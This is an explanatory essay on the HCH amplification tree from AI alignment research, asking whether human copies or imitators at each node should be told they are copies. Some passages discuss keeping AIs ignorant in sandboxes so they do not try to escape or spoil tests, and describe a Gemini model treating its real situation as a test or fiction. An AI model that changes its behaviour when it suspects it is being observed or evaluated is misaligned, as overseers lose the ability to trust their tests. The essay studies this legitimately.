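# Whether human copies in an amplification tree should be told that they are copies

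## How a tree of human copies answers questions, and what a copy could be told

Humans Consulting HCH (HCH, a recursive acronym) is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. It defines the right answer to a hard question as the answer a particular person would give if they could consult copies of themselves, who could consult further copies, and so on. Researchers have used HCH as a training target, hoping that a system that gives the same answers as this tree of copies might be far more capable than the person while still reflecting that person's judgment.

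Anyone who built such a tree, or trained a model to stand in for it, would have to decide what to tell each copy about its situation, especially whether to tell it that it is a copy. Authors have made scattered remarks about this choice but do not seem to have discussed it at length, so much of the argument has to come from the definitions.

### The definition

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced HCH in January 2016, in a short post that later reappeared on the forum LessWrong as paulfchristiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*. The post describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. An earlier wording of the post is easier to follow because it introduces the machine in two steps. In the first step, the machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if asked. This might save Hugh time, but the answers contain nothing he doesn't already know. In the second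 step, the Hugh whom the machine imitates has a question-answering machine too, which works the same way. When Hugh asks something, he now gets the answer he would have given after consulting the machine, and the answer from that consultation is also what Hugh would say after consulting the machine. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

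*Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an earlier and more mathematical version of the idea. It starts from a function J that takes a question and returns an answer, both stored as computer files. A person is given a question Q, a few days, a computer, friends to consult, and unlimited use of J. The essay defines R[J] as the function that returns whatever answer the person writes down at the end. Because the person can consult J, R[J] should be at least as good as J. If J = R[J], a few more days of reflection with J's help would change none of J's answers, and J reflects the person's considered judgment. HCH presents the same equation as a story in which Hugh's machine already gives the answers that Hugh would give while using it.

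At least one such J always exists, provided that J may answer at random some of the time. This follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which shows that certain continuous maps leave some point unmoved. But there may be more than one such J. If Hugh hands every question to the machine unchanged and reports back what it returns, R[J] equals J for every J, so any function, including one that answers "fish" to everything, would count as his considered judgment. Arbital describes a worse case, an answer V that leads whoever reads it to answer their own question with V. cousin_it raised much the same possibility in a comment on Christiano's post, and Christiano agreed that the definition picks out a whole class of solutions unless the queries are "well-founded".

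Well-founded means that every chain of subquestions ends in a question that Hugh answers unaided. Those answers do not depend on J. They determine the answers one step up, and so on up to the original question, which therefore has only one possible answer.

### One question, three parts

The resulting branching structure is an amplification tree. Each node is one session in which the person works on one question, and the root is the node that receives the original question.

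*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives an example that carries over directly to a tree of human copies. A city wants to know which of two designs for a public transport system is better. Hugh, at the root, could make a snap judgment, but instead he sends three questions to three copies of himself: how the designs compare in usefulness, how they compare in total cost, and what could go wrong with each. The copy with the cost question finds it too large and splits it into construction, maintenance, non-monetary costs, and how to weigh present costs against later ones. Further down, a copy has to find comparable projects and estimate what they cost. This task is small enough to do directly, so the copy does it and sends the figure up.

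Suppose three answers reach the root: the first design serves more people, the second is a fifth cheaper, and the first needs a tunnel whose cost is hard to predict. To decide between the designs, Hugh has to make value judgments about how much a wider service is worth and how much risk the city should accept. The appeal of the scheme is that these are his own judgments at every node. The Hugh at the root has not seen the comparable projects, and the copy that looked them up may not know about the tunnel.

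A tree of this kind can answer some questions that no person could. Arbital gives the example of a mediocre player deciding who wins at chess. The player asks copies, for each move White could make, whether White wins from the resulting position. The copies do the same with the moves that follow, until they reach checkmates, which anyone can recognise. The player's considered judgment about who wins would be perfect. Most questions can't be divided into subquestions so neatly, and the main dispute about HCH as a source of good answers is how many can be divided well enough.

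### The size of the tree

In the thread under Christiano's post, cousin_it asked what HCH could do with limits on it, and proposed one day of thinking per person, ten queries each to the next level, and ten levels in total. Neither side wrote out the number of sittings this implies, but the sum is short:

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111.

At one day per node, that is about 3 million person-years. Nine in ten of the nodes are on the bottom level, where there are no further copies to ask, and exactly one is the root. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, pointed out that the ideal also requires time to stop for each person while the copies below work, so that waiting uses up none of the day.

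Christiano guessed that a tree of this size could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if nodes could pass each other references to stored material, though he added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) raised a similar doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He asked how a collection of copies that can each learn no more than algebra in a day could invent a technique that relies on calculus, except by mechanically carrying out a computation that none of them understands. Christiano thought they disagreed about how far intellectual work can be divided, and wanted to settle the question by experiment.

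### Who or what sits at a node

Christiano describes the machine as "perfectly imitating" Hugh and, a sentence later, describes Hugh as consulting "a copy of Hugh". Ben Pace's short Alignment Forum reference entry on the idea, *Humans Consulting HCH*, describes people consulting "simulations of themselves". These phrases suggest rather different things, but the definition is compatible with all of them because it constrains only the machine's output.

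The difference between simulating a person and emulating one matters a good deal for what to tell a copy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as something that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that led to them. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

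An emulation of Hugh would reproduce the workings of his brain in a computer, and it might have experiences. It would arrive at its node with his memories and his beliefs about where he is, so a message saying "you are a copy" would tell it something it didn't know. An imitator is a trained model that predicts what Hugh would write. It may have no experiences, and the same message would change its output only if the model predicts that Hugh would write something different after reading it. Both count as copies here, and the living Hugh is the original.

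A living participant, an ordinary person who answers one of the tree's questions so that a model can learn from the answer, can also sit at a node. Telling this person "you are a copy" would be a lie, but an imitator may learn from them how to behave at a copy's node.

Nobody can yet make an emulation or an imitator as faithful as HCH assumes. Emulation is very far from that standard. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes in any organism. Wiring diagrams have come further, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces one for the complete brain of a male fruit fly, but a wiring diagram supplies only part of what an emulation needs. Imitators exist, but most are poor likenesses. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models fill in personality questionnaires as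 a given individual would, and in many configurations the models' answers stayed close to what they would have predicted for people in general. GPT-4, now an old model, was the most convincing exception, but only within limits. Newer models may do better, but a low average error is weak evidence of a likeness, since a guess near the middle of the population is fairly close for most people.

The practical route to HCH is a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give those answers on its own. The person has a better model to consult after each round, so the model should end up approximating what Christiano and colleagues call "an exponentially large team of copies of H", where H is the person.

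The trained model may not contain anything like the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect the division into subquestions to be an artifact of training, with the model reaching its answers in some other way. If that happens, the model contains no copy that could be told what it is. The designer would have to disclose anything earlier, either in what the living participants hear before they answer or in the text that accompanies each question. The participants also do only part of the work. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the replies, and in Arbital's description, the living person steps in for only about one question in a hundred.

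Nobody has seriously tested any of this with people. The 2018 experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explained that an actual human would have introduced complications, and left that for later. In 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* still listed the method among those that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. The experiments so far therefore give no evidence about how a person at a node behaves, whether or not they believe they are a copy.

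### What the definition leaves open

The question of what a copy knows came up in the comments on Christiano's post, when Richard_Kennaway asked how the recursion stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of him must do the same, and so must the copy after that. If the chain does stop at the nth copy, which Kennaway wrote as Hugh^n, something must lead that copy to act differently from the one before. Kennaway asked, "Does Hugh^n know he's Hugh^n?"

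A commenter called Vaniver explained how the splitting stops. In Vaniver's example, Hugh cannot prove a conjecture directly, but he sees that it would follow from three lemmas, A, B and C, so he sends each to a copy. The copy with lemma A sees that it would follow from three smaller lemmas and sends those on. The copy with the first of these proves it. All the copies follow the same rule, which is to answer the question if they can and split it if they can't, and they act differently because they have different questions. So the tree can end without any copy knowing that it is a copy. Vaniver did not say whether the copies do know, and nobody else in the thread discussed it.

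The definition does not settle whether a copy should know that it is a copy, either. The machine returns what Hugh would answer if he had the machine, but the definition does not specify his circumstances. The machine could imitate Hugh at his own desk, where he correctly believes that he is the original, in which case every copy would falsely believe the same. It could equally well return what Hugh would answer after learning that he was a copy. Or the designer could leave the choice to Hugh, who can add a line to any subquestion telling the copy who reads it that it is a copy.

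The considered-judgment version looks stricter. Arbital's description keeps the person's surroundings fixed, so every node is "the same two days unfolding over and over again" with a different question and a different J. This rules out leaving a note on the desk at some nodes but not others, although no author seems to have pointed this out. In cousin_it's tree, a note reading "you are a copy" would be true at 1,111,111,110 nodes and false at the root.

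A designer might want only the copies to see the note telling them they are copies. Let R[J] be what Hugh answers without the note, and R′[J] what he answers with it. The copies then satisfy J = R′[J], while the root produces R[J], which may differ from J. If the note doesn't change Hugh's answers, R and R′ are the same function and the designer can ignore the issue. If it does, the tree computes what Hugh would conclude with advice from people who have been told they are copies, rather than what he would conclude on reflection. That advice may be better or worse, and the definition doesn't settle which. Putting the note inside the question preserves the equation, but the copies then answer a different question from the one Hugh would have faced at his desk.

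### Five things a copy could learn

"Telling the copies" can mean several things, and a designer could do some of them without the others. At least five facts about a node's situation are worth keeping apart:

- That the reader is a copy. An emulation could learn this and nothing else, and might go on to suppose that it is the only copy and has years ahead of it.
- That there are many copies. The original can know this perfectly well, having set up the tree, and it does not tell a reader whether he is the original.
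- That the copy will soon end. The agents in Yudkowsky's account of the proposal run for at most one day in total before termination. Yudkowsky understood the limit to come from the training, which could not collect enough examples if each sitting lasted a month. For an emulation this could be the most upsetting of the five facts. A living participant goes home at the end of the same day.
- Where the reader sits in the tree. Vaniver suggested passing down a count of how often the question has been split, or its whole history, so that copies could notice when they were going round in circles. If living participants also answer subquestions from deep in the tree, the count alone does not show that its reader is a copy.
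- What the answer is for. Christiano once described to Yudkowsky a system of people who live for a single day and have no view of the global picture. Something similar already happens among AI systems: in *Hermes* (2026), where a language model delegates work to subagents, a subagent sees its own task and never the original problem.

Withholding the purpose of a subtask can spoil the work even when no human is doing it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks drew out what a conversation was about but left out the question of whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. A designer could have fixed this by stating the purpose, without mentioning copies.

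From here on, disclosure means telling a copy that it is a copy, and concealment means keeping this from it, by silence or by a false account of its situation. The other four facts matter when a copy could infer from them that it is a copy, or when learning them causes the harm that people attribute to disclosure. For example, Christiano has worried that copies who know what they are may behave erratically. It matters in practice whether this would come from knowing that they are copies or from knowing that they have only until this evening to live.

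## The case for telling the copies

A copy in an amplification tree does one part of a joint job, and the practical case for telling it what it is starts from there. People usually do their part of a job better if they know how the whole is organised and what they can and can't do themselves. No author seems to have set this out as an argument about HCH. The commenters on Christiano's post stated parts of it, writers on brain emulation stated others, and the rest follows from the definition. (There is a moral case for honesty too, which would hold even if the lie did the work no harm.)

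### Passing the question on

Suppose Hugh knows only that the machine on his desk gives good answers. When he gets a hard question, the obvious thing to do is type it in word for word. The copy who receives it has the same question, the same machine and the same belief that the machine gives good answers, so the copy types the question in too. Vaniver pointed out in the comments that this builds "an infinite tower that never does any work".

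Forwarding the question would make sense if the machine were an oracle. But once Hugh understands that his question goes to someone exactly like him, he can see that the copy will forward it if he does, and that someone has to do some thinking. A copy that wrongly believes it is the original can see this too. Both need to know where the machine's answers come from, which is different from knowing whether they are the original or a copy.

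The commenters offered several ways to make sure that the tree ends. One was a rule that Hugh may ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own, under a well-ordering, so that no series of ever smaller questions can go on for ever. Hugh could guess how many whole hours he would need to answer each question alone, and ask only questions with a lower number than his own question has. Whole numbers of hours can't keep falling without reaching zero, whereas fractions of an hour could keep halving for ever. A copy can follow this rule without knowing anything about itself or its place in the tree.

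Vaniver's idea of passing down the question's history requires telling the copy a bit more. If question A depends on B, B on C, and C on A, the copy working on C can find A in the history and report that it is stuck instead of repeating the loop. To do this, it has to know its position in the tree, but not that it is a copy.

The same information also works in a design where nobody is a copy. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research organisation Ought, describes trees of human workers who have fifteen minutes each. In one version, the workers take turns at a single problem, and each receives the problem, the previous worker's draft and the number of turns left. A worker who sees that no turns are left knows that nobody will revise the draft afterwards. In the branching version, each worker has a budget of further sittings and decides how many to give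 to each subquestion. A budget would also prevent the infinite tower. If Hugh has 100 sittings and every copy forwards the question with whatever is left, the first 99 copies waste their time, but the hundredth has no sittings left to give and must answer.

A commenter in a later discussion of HCH proposed a strategy that requires more of the copies. Hugh first asks for the best ideas on AI alignment that "I can come up with during 1,000,000 iterations". Whoever receives the question with the number N asks the machine the same question with N−1, builds on the answer, and passes the result up. At N = 1, the person works without the machine. At two weeks per iteration, this adds up to about 38,000 years of work, minus the time each copy spends reading the previous copy's answer.

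N only gives a position, but the word "I" is harder to interpret. A copy at N = 412,000 has to read "I" as covering itself and the 411,999 copies below it, and to understand that it has arrived in the middle of a plan. A copy that believes it is the original remembers making the plan and thinks it hasn't yet typed the first question, so it could still follow the instructions only if it didn't think very hard about them.

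Copies may also need to do different things. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* suggests that people could copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem. Say there are ten approaches, the best with a 30% chance of working and the others with 10% each. Ten identical copies that each believe they are working alone will all choose the best one, and they will all succeed or all fail, so the chance stays at 30%. If they take one approach each, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁹, or about 73%. A copy has a reason to take a poor approach only if it knows that others have the better ones. It doesn't need to know that those others are copies, though, so an instruction like "nine others are working on this, please take approach seven" would be enough.

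Coordination is therefore a very good reason to explain to the copies how the amplification tree works, but a much weaker reason to tell them that they are copies.

### A phone call that nobody makes

A copy that believes it is the original also reasons from false premises, and some of these will get into its answers. The city's transport question from the previous section is an example, though the figures here are invented.

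The copy pricing construction for the first design has to estimate the cost of the tunnel. Similar tunnels cost about 100 million in dry ground and 200 million in wet. The copy thinks the ground is dry, and it remembers a former colleague, Marta, who dug under the same river and would know for certain. It is five o'clock. Hugh, at his own desk, would write down 100 million and ring Marta in the morning, so just before its session ends, the copy writes: "Tunnel about 100 million. Will check the ground with Marta tomorrow and correct if necessary."

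One level up, the copy with the cost question receives the figure. It might have made its own query about the ground, but someone already seems to be handling that. It totals the costs at 500 million for the first design and 400 million for the second, and reports that the second is a fifth cheaper, with one figure awaiting confirmation.

At the root, Hugh decides that the first design's wider service is worth up to 150 million extra. It would cost 100 million more than the other design, so he recommends it. A week later he has heard nothing more about the tunnel and takes that as good news. If the ground is wet, the first design will cost 600 million, which is 200 million more than the other, and he has recommended the wrong one by his own standard.

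A plain bad estimate might have done less damage, because the two people above would have had no particular reason to leave it alone. A copy that knew it was a copy would have written that the tunnel costs 100 million in dry ground and 200 million in wet, that it couldn't find out which kind of ground it was, and that Marta would know. The Hugh at the root, who has a telephone, could then have called her.

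To avoid making the promise, the copy has to know not only that it is a copy but also that it ends tonight, or at least that it can't call anyone.

An imitator can make the mistake without believing anything. If a model has learned from what Hugh writes at his own desk, and Hugh often writes that he will check tomorrow, the model will write it too. To prevent this, the designer would have to collect the training answers while Hugh has no phone and can't return to the question, or have him answer as if that were so.

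A designer could easily catch some of these errors by searching the answers for promises. It is harder to notice when a copy skips a check without saying so because it plans to do the check next week.

### How far to trust the tree

Each copy also has to decide how to use the replies it gets, and that decision depends partly on the tree. Ought warns that flaws can spread through the whole computation if a worker doesn't make clear how far others can rely on her result. The risk grows with the size of the tree. If each sitting independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, a tree of 111 sittings has about a 67% chance of at least one failure.

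In a tree of copies, the failures won't be independent. Suppose Hugh asks three experts a yes-or-no question. Each expert is right 80% of the time, and all three answer yes. If he had no view beforehand and the experts err independently, the odds that yes is correct are 64 to 1, or about 98%. If the three are identical copies who received the same question in the same words, the second and third answers add nothing, and he should stay at 80%. He has to know where the answers come from to choose the right calculation.

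A copy that believes it is the original will make another mistake, even if it knows all about the machine. It will think it is the living person who reviews the machine's output, and so count its own agreement as an outside check. It may even add that a human has reviewed the answer and is satisfied. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, this could happen at all nine levels below the root. Hugh would then receive an answer that appeared to have passed nine human reviews, when every reviewer was a copy of him. Such reviews would still catch arithmetic errors, but they would do little about a mistake that Hugh reliably makes. No author seems to have raised this problem, which bears more directly on the copy's status than any question about coordination does.

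Ought also describes a command called "reflect", which turns the tree of questions and answers into an object that workers can examine. It is meant for failures that nobody can see from a single node because each step looks reasonable on its own. If the tree includes the questions above a worker's own, examining it can also replace some communication. For example, a worker who doesn't know which unit would be most useful can have someone look at what the people above are trying to do.

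In a tree of copies, that record would contain thousands of sittings in Hugh's own style, including the one the reader was in the middle of. A designer who wanted to keep copies from learning that they were copies would have to disable the command or falsify the record, and a falsified record is of little use for finding faults.

### Copies who know and don't mind

All this assumes that a copy that knows what it is will do its work. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, gives the fullest account of a society in which copies do. His "ems" are brain emulations that have taken over most jobs. "Spurs" do most of their work. These are copies that an em makes at the start of a working day, and they end or retire by the end of it. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from a task.

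Many spur tasks last about an hour because a spur can stop when a person would need to rest. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the book as saying that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, so people need to spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks, with a break every hour or two.

Hanson's ems, which are emulated human minds, know that they are copies and want reliable records of their copy history. When a spur (a short-lived copy made for one task) ends, they think of it as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as someone who died. Knowing that they are copies also makes some jobs possible. If an em wants to convince another em without revealing a secret, each can put a spur into a sealed "safe". The two spurs talk there, and only one bit, a yes or a no, comes out. A spur that expected to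 return to its normal life afterwards would have a reason to withhold something.

Hanson has no copies to observe. He assumes that emulations are cheap and applies standard results from economics and other sciences, usually supposing competitive markets with little regulation. His chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) uses a similar mixture of basic social theory, common sense and trend projection.

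Hanson attributes ems' willingness to end mainly to selection. As Slate Star Codex explains his argument, at least some ems won't mind ending, and they will volunteer for short tasks and outcompete the rest. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he expects most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans. He also compares an em's ending to attending a party and then completely forgetting it. Most people wouldn't say that the partygoer had died.

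One reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected to both arguments. A drug that erased the party so perfectly would have to keep a complete copy of the earlier brain state somewhere, so the ordinary-sounding story already involves a spur. And even if selection favours ems who make spurs, it could favour those who are willing to die, as it has in honeybees and ants, equally with those who think that ending isn't death.

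Bryan Caplan, another economist, asked on Econlib why such a tiny, hand-picked sample wouldn't consist of the most "robot-like" humans, in which case analogies from ordinary people would fail. Karnofsky found the book fascinating but overly specific, and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much.

The selection argument is weaker still for a tree. An economy can draw on the whole population to find the few hundred people who don't mind, but the designer presumably chose Hugh for his judgment. The designer could look for someone with good judgment who is also content to end this evening, but such a person may have unusual views about death, risk and the future, which are among the subjects we might most want the tree's advice on.

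Hanson's ems aren't always sure of their situation either, because they agree to spend time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. Hanson thinks that ems in odd circumstances will suspect a simulation and be especially loyal and reliable as a result. If he is right, uncertainty improves their conduct, which is an argument against telling the copies.

In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes a less suitable volunteer. A digital person with a deadline orders a temporary copy, half listens to the company's explanation, and wakes in a hotel room to a video call from himself. The original asks him to write the first half of the report and promises that he can then have dinner with friends and go to sleep, after which his life will go on without that day's memories. The copy protests that he never wanted to be the copy and suspects that this is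 dying. He then gets better offers. He can retire to a slower-running community, or he can stay on permanently at normal speed, on the condition that neither of them ever makes a temporary copy again.

Karnofsky thinks most people would have this conversation in their heads before they agreed, and that the company should ideally require consultations. A designer could do the same by telling Hugh everything before the scan and seeing how he reacts. Hanson notes that preparation takes less work per copy when one prepared em is copied many times, and in cousin_it's tree one long talk with Hugh would prepare more than a billion nodes. Each copy would wake up remembering the plan and would only need to learn which Hugh it was.

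### Telling a copy everything else

A designer could get many of these benefits without telling a copy that it is one. Imagine a card on the desk at each node, with four lines on it:

- You have one question and one day. You can't contact anyone outside, and you won't come back to this.
- The person who asked will see only what you write.
- Others have split this question three times already. Here is its history, and you may spend up to twelve further sittings on it.
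- The machine's answers come from people who know what you know, have a day each, and tend to make the same mistakes as you.

The card would stop the infinite tower, the promise to ring Marta and the habit of counting one opinion three times. But Ought's workers would get much the same information about their position, and none of them is a copy. This is the most serious objection to the case for disclosure, because it means the case depends very little on whether the person is a copy.

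Part of the reply is that a card corrects only the false beliefs that the designer thought of. Hugh's belief that he is at his own desk on an ordinary day supports many others, such as that the news he remembers reading yesterday is only a day old, or that he will remember what he learns today. A copy that knows what it is and how the tree works can figure out for itself which of these beliefs no longer hold.

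Some true and useful lines also can't go on the card unless it tells the copy what he is. Suppose the scan took place in March and the tree runs in November. A copy estimating the price of steel needs to know that his information is eight months old. But "it is November and your knowledge stops in March" makes no sense to someone who remembers going to bed last night in March and doesn't know he is a copy. The designer could supply a current steel price without explanation, but would have to do the same for everything else that had changed and that the copy might rely on.

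How much this matters depends on the question. A copy can prove a lemma just as well if it wrongly thinks it is March, so the card is probably enough for that kind of work. The card works worst on broad questions about what the city ought to do, because a copy may draw on anything it believes about the world or its own place in it, and the designer can't know in advance which of those beliefs to correct.

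## The case for concealing it

The card from the last section leaves the copy thinking it is Hugh at his own desk, and the case for concealment is that the designer should want this. The tree uses copies of Hugh because he has good judgment, but everything we know about his judgment comes from ordinary days, when he expected to go home in the evening and live with his decisions. He may judge just as well after learning that he is a copy, but nobody has ever observed a person in that situation.

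### The judgment of a person on an ordinary day

Christiano came close to this argument in *Safe AI from question-answering*, a post about a different scheme. In that scheme, an AI has a box that answers yes-or-no questions. Whenever the AI must choose between two actions, it asks the box which one its user would prefer after thinking about the situation at great length. The box only estimates the result of this deliberation, which nobody carries out, so the deliberation can be as long as the designer likes. The hypothetical user might develop new branches of science or simulate a whole civilisation before answering.

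Christiano proves that the AI makes the best possible use of its box. If the user, after all that thought, would rate another AI's results higher, the difference between their ratings is the sum of the differences at each decision. So on some questions the other AI's choices must be right more often than the box's answers, and its builder must have had a better question-answerer. The AI can therefore disappoint its user only if the box is weak, or if the definition of the user or of the deliberation is bad. For example, if the hypothetical Hugh would decide that nothing he saw was real and answer at random, the AI could do no better than chance.

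Christiano had roughly this worry. He wrote that the user's experiences while deliberating would be "completely unlike their everyday experiences", and that a user might, for example, become convinced of being in a simulation and start behaving erratically. Nobody could run the process to check, or collect examples from it to train on. He found these problems troubling but not fatal. He expected that if the system failed, it would probably just not work, and he thought success more likely than a malign failure.

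Christiano's user is in a much stranger situation than Hugh would be. Hugh avoids most of that strangeness because a node in the tree lasts a day and contains one question, but a note saying "you are a copy" would restore some of it. Christiano doesn't discuss such a note, but his worry about strangeness easily extends to it.

His point about testing applies less to emulations, because a designer who had them could tell a few hundred that they were copies and watch what happened. But a test that small could miss a rare problem. If 1% of copies behaved erratically when told, 300 trials would have about a 5% chance of showing no incident, and 1% of cousin_it's tree is 11 million sittings. The difficulty is worse with an imitator, because it learns from living people, none of whom has ever truthfully been told that he is a copy. They can pretend, or the designer can lie to them, but the model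 would still be guessing how Hugh would take the news, whereas it can predict him on an ordinary day from its training examples.

Yudkowsky raised a related problem in an argument with Christiano about "genies", AIs that carry out orders and check with a human along the way. Christiano had suggested a version that asks the human only occasionally and otherwise acts on a prediction of the human's answer. He thought it would fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or the ordinary genie would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015) replied that this holds only if people behave the same when they have no memory of the last 99 questions, which the AI only simulated asking. Someone who had actually answered all 99 might be bored, suspicious or much better at the job.

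He also worried about small errors adding up. Suppose a person would make a particular important remark in about one of every hundred rounds. In any one round, the best prediction is that the person won't make it, so a system that always makes the best prediction will leave it out of all hundred.

Hugh's copies don't remember one another's sittings, whatever the designer tells them, but the designer can arrange the sittings so that they don't need to. If each sitting is an ordinary day with one fresh question, the copy is in the same position as a real Hugh who sat down that morning and hasn't answered anything yet. If the designer tells him that he is one of a billion copies, nine levels down, he is in a situation that no living Hugh has been in. Yudkowsky was writing about memory and didn't draw this conclusion.

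In another exchange, about schemes that copy a trustworthy person called Bob, Yudkowsky said that sufficiently complicated treatment would break even a perfect simulation of Bob, because it would break the real Bob too. He expected HCH to fail long before that, mainly through errors in the copying. A day in the tree is not very complicated treatment, but simply telling Bob that he is a copy and will stop existing that evening might be enough to break him.

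### What belief in a simulation might do

Years before Hanson wrote his book about ems who know what they are and get on with their work, he asked in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) how people with ordinary preferences should behave if they might be living in a simulation. He imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium that exists so that one guest from the future can attend. If the guest gets bored, the simulation may stop. If the guest wanders out into the city, the computer may erase the people at the party and simulate people in the street instead. Simulated partygoers who want to go on living should therefore keep everyone amused and discourage them from leaving. They would have little reason to save for retirement or to help the poor in Ethiopia, whom this simulation does not include.

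Nobody can know that they are at this particular party, but Hanson thinks most of the possibilities support the same advice. He argues that people who might be in a simulation should care less about others, live more for today, be entertaining and keep the famous people around them happy.

A copy that followed this advice would be a poor adviser on public transport, because the choice between the two designs depends on what a wider service is worth to people the copy will never meet, over decades it won't see. But Hanson's reasons for caring less assume that distant people may be fake and that the future may never come. In the tree's case, the city is real, somebody will dig the tunnel, and the answer goes to a Hugh who has to live there. A copy that knows this has as much reason to care about the passengers as the original does. Hanson's advice better fits a copy that notices something odd,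 can't explain it, and concludes that nothing around it is real. Hanson is also only giving advice, and offers no evidence that people who suspect a simulation behave this way.

Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, imagines researchers who study the causes of the First World War by running a very large number of simulated histories with different starting conditions and looking for trends. If the people in one of these histories discover that they are in a simulation, and this changes the course of events, the run becomes useless as evidence about the war. Greene thinks researchers might terminate such a simulation, unless its purpose is to study what people do when they find out. He thinks physicists should weigh this risk before they test whether our own universe is a simulation.

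Telling the copies in an amplification tree that they are copies would likewise change what the tree measures. Greene's exception also applies, because a designer who wanted to know what Hugh would conclude after learning he was a copy would have to tell him.

Greene also distinguishes philosophical reasoning about simulations from experiments that might detect one. People in an unsimulated world can reason that they might be in a simulation, so a simulated history can include this reasoning and still match the real one. The two histories diverge if the simulated people observe something that only people in a simulation could observe. By the same logic, the original Hugh may wonder whether he is a copy, so a copy that wonders the same thing is still faithful to him. A note that only the copies receive would make their day differ from his.

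The comparison is limited, though, because Greene's researchers want simulated people to do what real people would have done, mistakes included, while the designer of a tree wants good answers and would welcome copies who were more careful than Hugh. Being faithful to Hugh matters mainly when nobody can check the answer, because then his judgment is the only reason to trust it. For example, an engineer can check the price of a tunnel, but it is much harder to check how much risk the city should accept.

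Cannell has argued for keeping artificial minds ignorant of what they are. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), his original post on LessWrong, proposes raising a community of AIs in a virtual world where they would rationally believe they were human. They wouldn't try to escape, because they would have no reason to think they were confined. The operators could listen to their thoughts, pause and rewind time, and might eventually let the most ethical of them out. One commenter asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant adult in a similar way. Cannell replied that holding a mind that lacks the information to tell whether it is in a box is a fundamentally different problem from holding one that knows its captors exist.

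His later post, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), adds a reason unrelated to escape. Cannell wants to test whether a design produces altruistic agents. If the agents think that life is a test with a reward at the end, they have a selfish reason to behave well, and the testers can't tell whether they are altruistic. He warns that awareness of the simulation "could spoil our testing process". He would therefore have the agents grow up in worlds with magic instead of computers, and preferably without a god who judges them.

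Hardly any of this helps a designer who copies a grown man. Cannell's agents wouldn't have words for computation or simulation, but Hugh does, and he may have helped to design the tree, so the designer would have to deceive him about a subject he knows well. Cannell's point about testing applies better to him, since a copy that knows people are studying its answers may start writing for them.

Language models provide a little evidence of what happens when a reader stops believing its situation is real. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) describes a Google model, since superseded, helping with a piece of writing. Its instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model took this date to be in the future, treated the text as fiction, and began editing it for flow, clarity and internal consistency. A copy that thought the transport question was made up might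 likewise produce a consistent estimate without much regard for what tunnels cost.

A true statement set the model off. The date didn't fit what it had learned, and nothing explained the gap. A copy from a March scan would be in much the same position if it found a card giving the date as November. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that a designer should either hide such facts completely or explain them properly.

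### How one copy's distress could spread

One distressed copy among a billion wouldn't matter much if its distress didn't spread, but it can spread because copies read one another's work. An essay on whether HCH would give good answers calls a set of messages an "attractor" if a person who receives one of them will write another from the same set, and gives "really sad text" as an example. If Hugh reliably responds to really sad text by writing more of it, the sadness can pass through any number of sittings.

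Attractors also correct themselves. If one message is a little more cheerful than the rest, the next reader's natural reactions pull the tone back down. The author therefore expects lasting attractors to look like exaggerated ordinary human nature rather than a hypnotic pattern that a small copying error would ruin. The author later added that having the same person at every node probably makes attractors larger, longer-lived and weirder. The author presents most of this as speculation.

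The essay doesn't discuss what the copies know about themselves, so applying it to disclosure is an inference. Suppose every copy starts the day with a note saying that it is a copy and will end tonight. One of them takes this badly, and under its estimate for the tunnel it adds that it can't see why any of this matters. The copy above it had been coping with the same news until it read that comment. An office might have a colleague with a different temperament who could steady them both, but the tree has none because every copy is Hugh.

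Whether the distress dies out depends mostly on how catching it is. In cousin_it's tree, each copy above the bottom level reads ten answers. Let p be the chance that one distressed answer upsets its reader, and x the fraction of copies in distress on some level. Then the fraction on the level above is

1 − (1 − px)¹⁰,

which is about 10px when x is small. Distress therefore grows on its way up if p is more than one in ten and shrinks if p is less. Say the note upsets 1% of the copies on the bottom level and nobody else directly. If p is one in five, there is about a 78% chance that the distress reaches the Hugh at the root, who never saw a note. If p is one in twenty, the chance is about 0.002%.

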